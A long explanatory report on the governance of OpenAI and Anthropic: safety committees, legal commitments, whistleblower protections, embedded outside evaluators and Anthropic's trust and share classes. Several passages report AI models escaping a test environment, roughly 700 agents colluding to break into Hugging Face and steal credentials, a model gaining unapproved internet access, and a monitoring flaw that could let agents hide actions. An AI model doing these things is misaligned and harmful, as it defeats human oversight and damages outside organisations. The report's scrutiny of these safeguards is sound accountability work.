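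But OpenAI can no longer withdraw these promises on its own. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for its Class N shares. The notice gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, to sue, but it does not confer a veto. Delaware's attorney general can act too. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

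The promises are only partly enforceable, however. The Californian agreement sets no penalties, and because it applies only to the two parties, an employee or customer can't rely on it in court. Not for Private Gain, the campaign group that fought the restructuring, concluded that the charter's pledge to help a rival that is close to building AGI does not legally bind the company, because the pledge is not in its certificate of incorporation.

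The campaigners pointed out that investors can also remove directors. This takes two thirds of the shareholders' votes, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, this would have been very hard in October 2025. The Foundation held 26% of the shares, so the other shareholders would have needed Microsoft's 27% and about 84% of everyone else's. The Foundation would then have chosen the replacements.

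### Two formal requests for a delay

The committee normally gets involved late in the process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most serious risks, an internal group called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees their decisions.

At the time of the restructuring, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever used its power. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. A few days later, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, and said its proceedings were confidential.

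He was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that many other times its questions or requests for data had ended up delaying a model. He also said it had met no pushback. Not for Private Gain (2026) found the testimony encouraging, in a review that was otherwise critical of OpenAI's governance.

Kolter was under oath, and such a committee exists to make decisions like delaying a release. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee wanted fixed. He was also testifying in a case in which OpenAI benefited from showing that nonprofit control was real. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has only asked for delays that caused them little trouble.

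### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in what it believed was a closed environment. The models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems to solve difficult tasks. In September, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described this as the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI had found.

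About 1,200 AI agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not for Private Gain. Around 700 of them joined the attack, which stole internal credentials and copied private code. The campaigners' review, which draws on OpenAI's own technical report, describes several missed warnings:

- In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were communicating with each other but did not understand how serious this was.
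- On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced the break-in, which it had reported to the police. Only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible, about a week after the attack.

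OpenAI also had automated monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on these tests.

The committee is known to have been involved only after the incident. OpenAI said that outside specialists were helping it review the incident and that the committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI was also regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their effect, according to SecurityBrief US. The public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, or whether it had any say in resuming the tests in July.

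The committee's clearest power, to stop a release, would not have helped, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could probably have demanded safer tests. But a committee that mostly reviews models shortly before release will learn of dangers that arise during testing only if staff report them.

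Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The incident raises that question, but carelessness doesn't prove that anyone put money first. The rule also binds directors, and the people who restarted the tests may not have been directors. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need internal records of what the directors knew and discussed.

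California's attorney general is investigating the incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreement. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

In July, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argued that the break-in showed the limits of letting companies manage such risks voluntarily. OpenAI's duties to the attorneys general are not entirely voluntary, but they did not prevent the incident either. They mainly put officials in a stronger position to ask questions afterwards. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, though the campaigners considered OpenAI's case the most serious. OpenAI's unusual structure had not made it safer than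 its rivals in this respect.

### The pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI had a second reason for caution in early August, when Astra, a model it had not yet released, appeared to have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Critical is the higher of two thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. A model at the lower threshold, "High", needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

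OpenAI explained its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra would remain paused until OpenAI moved it to more secure systems. OpenAI said the stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The expanded monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

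The largest run restarted on August 28. About three weeks later, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These pauses are the clearest sign since the restructuring that OpenAI will make a real sacrifice for safety, because weeks of training are hard for a leading AI company to give up. But OpenAI began the first pause only after its models had attacked another company, when it was under intense public pressure. It also announced the pauses as the company's own decisions, and it is unclear whether the committee asked for either. If management chose them freely, it could also end them whenever it judged the new safeguards good enough.

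OpenAI's *Safety* page shows that the model had been released as GPT-6 Astra by late October. The company does not appear to have disclosed whether the committee first asked for a delay or further safeguards. OpenAI later held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, while releasing GPT-6.1 Sol. That could be another case of restraint, but the committee's role is also unclear.

### Safety rules that OpenAI can rewrite

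The Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level, so OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level. By September 2026 OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical without making the update. Not for Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards just as it needed them. The framework still dated from April 2025, although OpenAI had said it would review the document at least once a year. It also did not mention the committee's power under the agreements to halt a release.

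OpenAI had acknowledged part of the problem in August, when it announced it would rewrite the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The campaigners gave it some credit, but thought a framework should anticipate a serious incident rather than follow one.

They were also worried about a second document. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with a Californian law on advanced AI and with the European Union's code of practice. The Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework. Not for Private Gain compared the two documents and found that several commitments were weaker or missing in the one the law covers:

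| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them to evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | Does not have this responsibility |
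| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

OpenAI (2026) anticipated this kind of concern when it published the newer document, describing the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Companies normally promise regulators less than they hope to do, but the law gives OpenAI a reason to keep its most demanding promises out of the document that regulators can enforce. One of the commitments missing from that document concerns models used only inside the company, and such a model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

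OpenAI tightened its practices during the autumn. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document their safety arguments before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it could not yet do it rigorously.

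*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the rules that followed. OpenAI now prepares safety cases and reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. Its most advanced training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These rules cover the stage at which the Hugging Face incident happened, so they improve on a check just before release. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and the committee oversees them. But OpenAI wrote the rules and can change them. The committee could insist on keeping them if its approval right extends that far. By September, OpenAI had published neither the contract that sets out this right nor its definition of "safety and security". The campaigners could not tell whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's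 contract with the Pentagon earlier in the year.

### Part-time directors on two boards

Kolter's committee had four members in late 2025, all of them part-time directors. The three members other than Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who could stop a release had a duty to the business as well. They must set the company's financial interests aside when they decide on safety, but they may find this difficult. The agreement requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties.

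The committee also seems to lack staff of its own. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September. Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone oversaw the company full-time. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit "a grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He had been asked about research staff, so the remark may mean less than critics think, but it fits poorly with a nonprofit that is supposed to check the company's work.

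The committee has no staff, so it has to rely on what OpenAI's employees tell it. In October 2026 three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee a week after OpenAI dismissed them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. This is their side of a dispute, but if they are right, the committee's part-time directors will find it harder to learn about future problems, even with outside assessors now working inside OpenAI.

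Directors' other interests add to the conflict. The Foundation appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026, and each runs a financial company that is an OpenAI customer. The campaigners counted six of the ten directors at that point as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. The campaigners also feared that the Foundation's warrant, which pays off only if OpenAI's share price rises sharply, could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly.

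#### Paul Christiano joins

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and then founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He is also a senior technical adviser at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will not work there on model evaluations or anything related to OpenAI. He observes the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

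Christiano is an unusually independent choice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a meaningful risk that rapid AI progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control very soon. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

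His appointment also gave the Foundation the second nonprofit-only director it needed by late October. OpenAI had originally planned to move an existing director off the company's board, but it recruited someone new instead. It had already added Vélez and Vince to both boards, so the number of directors with seats on both rose from seven to nine. Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors now have no seat on the company's board. If nobody has left the committee, those two hold two of its five seats and need the support of at least one director who sits on both boards to win a vote.

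### The missing annual report

The first public report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission could answer many of these questions. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. The agreement requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI might argue it is not late yet. A long delay would still be a bad sign, because this is one of the few promises that anyone can check.

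In September, Not for Private Gain tried to assess all 20 concessions from public information. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with another eight, usually because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found three potentially breached: the mission-only rule, the duty to provide the Foundation with resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. It considered OpenAI partly compliant on protecting teenagers and others, and could not judge the rules on board committees and conflicts of interest. It postponed assessing the second nonprofit-only director and the annual report. The group firmly opposes the restructuring, but its review credits OpenAI where it found evidence of compliance.

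The campaigners asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee had intervened, what staff it had, and when it learned of the problems that led to the Hugging Face incident. The company may reveal much less. A scholar of nonprofit accountability pointed out in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* that a PBC's board decides which benefits and harms to report.

They also wanted confirmation that the committee's powers would continue after a stock market listing, which OpenAI plans for 2027 or sooner. Under the agreement, the Foundation keeps its right to appoint the company's directors for as long as it holds its Class N shares. Only the Foundation's board can give up those shares, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board.

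## Exit agreements, whistleblowing policies and embedded evaluators: who may speak publicly

OpenAI's board decides what goes into the company's annual report. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's problems has come from people who worked there. Former employees risked losing large sums if they criticised the company, until OpenAI withdrew that threat in 2024. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish some of what they find.

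### Equity in exchange for silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs in stages, as they stayed with the company. When they left, OpenAI asked them to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, risked losing equity that had already vested. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, dates the practice to 2017.

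The promise had no end date, and people who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. The agreement stayed secret for years because almost everyone signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. On May 11 he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that refusing had cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

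Vox published an investigation six days later, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. Altman apologised, promised that OpenAI would not take back anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known the agreements allowed this. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those terms. OpenAI told former staff in a memo that it had never cancelled any vested equity, which, if true, means the threat alone had been enough to keep people quiet.

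OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement. It promised to release former employees from the clause unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed agreements with the clause, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, after people outside the company began discussing the terms, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had been removing them since June 1. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against those who raised safety concerns.

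Publicity led both companies to change their contracts within weeks, but the law still allowed the original terms, so another AI company could offer them to its staff. Former employees also gained only limited freedom to speak. Kokotajlo could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still prevented him from freely publishing the evidence.

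### Four demands, partly met

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- **Allow criticism.** Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done this. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection.
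- **Provide an anonymous channel.** It should lead to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline two months before the letter, but its own staff handle the reports. No large developer appears to have given an independent organisation this role.
- **Support open criticism.** Staff should be able to raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. Companies readily agree with this, and it is hard to check.
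- **Do not retaliate over confidential information.** If other channels have failed, staff should be able to publish confidential information about risks without punishment. OpenAI has not accepted this, and no other large developer appears to have adopted it in full.

The last demand would give each employee roughly the power of a disclosure committee. Companies understandably object that one employee could misjudge a risk and publish something that helps a competitor or a criminal. But if employees lack that power, the company creating a risk also controls most of the evidence about it.

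### What OpenAI's policy allows

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. Employees may take a concern about safety, the law or company rules to a manager, human resources, the compliance or legal team, or a 24-hour anonymous hotline. The company prohibits retaliation and has confirmed that staff may go directly to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general (OpenAI, 2026).

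OpenAI still forbids disclosing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. It justifies this partly by citing its technology's importance to national security. An employee may therefore be able to give a worrying test result to the attorney general but not to a journalist.

OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some reach the board's audit committee. The company did not mention the Safety and Security Committee, which relies on what staff tell it. AIWI also found that OpenAI's ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise rather than a right employees can enforce. It found that the investigating teams may be too close to executives, and that the company might use legal privilege to keep an investigation's findings out of a later court case.

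AIWI could make these criticisms only because OpenAI had published the policy. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, the nonprofit rates six developers on how much they disclose about their whistleblowing systems:

| Level | What the company must disclose | Companies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | That it has a policy | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI |
| 1 | The policy itself, including who is protected, how to report and who investigates | OpenAI |
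| 2 | Results, such as how many reports it received and resolved, and what happened to the people who made them | None |

The ratings measure transparency alone, so a company could earn a high rating by publishing a bad policy or figures that show widespread retaliation. OpenAI's lead does not mean its staff are safer than Anthropic's. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had an unpublished policy and expected to share more soon.

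Level 2 is a realistic standard. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Such figures would be useful because AIWI's interviews suggest that many employees of leading AI companies do not know or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. One anonymous employee felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected reporting to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

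### What the law protects

OpenAI's old exit agreements may already have been illegal. Federal law does not allow companies to stop staff from warning regulators, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the agreements did this. Five senators wrote to Altman about the matter, but the SEC has not announced any action.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives some employees more specific protection. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), called it the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. These developers may not use contracts to stop safety staff from reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more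 than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a problem may not qualify. It protects those employees if they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to address the problem, but not if they go to the press.

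Most small AI companies fall outside SB 53, which applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Luthien, which makes tools for controlling other companies' systems, is far below that threshold. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Safe Superintelligence has no customers, so it would be exempt from these additional requirements even if it trained a very large model. Staff at smaller companies still have California's general protection for reporting illegal acts, but building a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal.

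The European Union's whistleblowing directive protects people who report violations of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports online. Companies with fewer than 50 workers generally do not need an internal reporting channel, but they still must not retaliate against people who report. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example if officials fail to act on a report in time or the danger is imminent.

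A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect good-faith reports of AI risks. Agreements that prevent such reports would be unenforceable. Employees could take their case to federal court instead of private arbitration and receive double back pay. AIWI describes the bill as still moving through Congress.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said that OpenAI attributed his dismissal to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends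 firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced.

Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI replied that all three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reported that the company denied dismissing them for raising concerns.

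Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI investigated the case itself and did not publish the evidence. OpenAI's policy did not protect the three if they shared trade secrets without permission, but if they only did their jobs and argued for safety, the dismissals were retaliation that the policy forbids. Without the evidence, OpenAI's remaining staff have to guess how much they may safely tell an evaluator.

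The three did at least speak out within days. Under the old exit terms, public criticism could have cost them their equity. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the same period and publicly attacked the company's safety culture, as Zvi Mowshowitz described in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. OpenAI's critics can now speak much more freely, but the dispute is largely about evidence that neither side has published.

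### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could supply some of that evidence. They work for an outside organisation but spend weeks or months inside an AI company. They have access to confidential systems, and written terms set out what they may publish. This makes them the closest existing equivalent of a disclosure committee. Axon's ethics advisers needed the company's permission to discuss unannounced products, whereas METR has published findings about models that Anthropic has not released.

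On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's safety tests, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

| Evaluator | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
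| METR at Anthropic | Not disclosed | Company computers, office space and internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | One assessment, with a second under discussion | Data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, with redactions |
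| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Findings, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not disclosed | Internal models and systems, including during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the November terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap, because the clearest warnings before the Hugging Face break-in came from what OpenAI's staff noticed and told each other. OpenAI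 replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a first step but noted that nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. California's attorney general has taken up part of that question. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the state sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and that he called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

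#### Who controls what they publish

Both companies' chief executives had promised evaluators editorial freedom in September. But as late as October 5 the companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

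The fear was reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. But to explain why a model is dangerous, an evaluator often needs the facts a company most wants to hide from rivals, such as how it trained the model.

Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators handle confidentiality better than OpenAI's. The company cannot veto a METR report but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This right to object makes it harder for Anthropic to use confidentiality as an excuse. Its newer evaluators have less freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator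 METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI can have confidential information removed from Apollo's reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot have information removed merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask for a delay. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

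A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of the most embarrassing facts. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors, which few are likely to do after the October dismissals, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

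#### Who can end the arrangement

Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot send its examiners away, because they work for a public authority with legal powers. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have promised to keep evaluators for a minimum number of years or to give up the right to choose them.

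Outside rules have added little so far. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation among its four measures without explaining how it should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out in a paper on how companies could describe the access they give.

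METR depends less on AI companies for money than most evaluators do. It accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But it still depends on the companies for access, and this has already affected its work. METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators after an incident.

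### What the evaluators have published

Most of the published reviews come from METR, and many of them predate the new agreements. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. In early 2026, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the removals it discloses, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

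The Hugging Face investigation, published in late August, revealed how large the incident had been. OpenAI first offered two days on site, but the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and that they warned the agents' judgment was much worse than a human researcher's.

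During the same summer, one researcher each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers did not verify this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received only a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Embedded evaluators can therefore make a company safer even when they can publish little, but the public then has to trust the company's account of the repairs.

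METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic were more critical. In October it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It did not think Anthropic could confidently rule out misalignment with its methods.

On November 5 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-defined tasks, though the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

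This is the best evidence so far that an invited evaluator will contradict its host. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic still let METR publish the conclusion, but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too.

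He may be right, since publishing a recipe for faster AI development could increase the risk METR was warning about. But a regulator could examine the full evidence without publishing it, and no public authority appears to have done so here. McCandlish also said this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. By early December, none of OpenAI's four assessors appeared to have published a report under the November agreements.

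## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors

Evaluators such as METR can publish criticism of Anthropic, but they can't change what it does. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to have that power. The trust's members hold no shares in the company and elect most of its directors. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and wrote an early version of the trust into that year's investment documents. It took its present form in 2023. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, it kept the trust but also gave its founders a majority of ordinary shareholder votes. That majority lasts until fewer than three founders or their successors remain.

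### The design of 2023

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but thought that status was too weak on its own because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. The trust would be a shareholder with power over directors and no financial reason to favour profit.

The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

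The trust elects directors through a special class of shares, Class T. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It would be able to elect a majority within four years. The shares carried a tiny financial claim in 2023 and now carry none.

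Trustees may ask for any information they reasonably need, but Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain major actions, a right that Axon's advisers lacked.

Enforcement is weaker. If the trustees neglected the mission, only Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough could sue to enforce the trust, and they are the parties it exists to restrain. Members of the public can't sue. Anthropic does not appear to have signed an agreement with state attorneys general like the one that binds OpenAI.

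Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes. The trustees could agree on changes with the shareholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages in its announcement.

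When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The trust could elect only a minority of the board at the time, which made this assurance easy to give.

### Five classes of shares

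Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes the company's new structure. Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
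| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | None |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes, so its founders would keep their majority however many Class A shares the company issued. Luthien's founders would gradually lose theirs as they sold shares to new investors.

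Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how to use the share, and the other founders can outvote Dario Amodei, the chief executive. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

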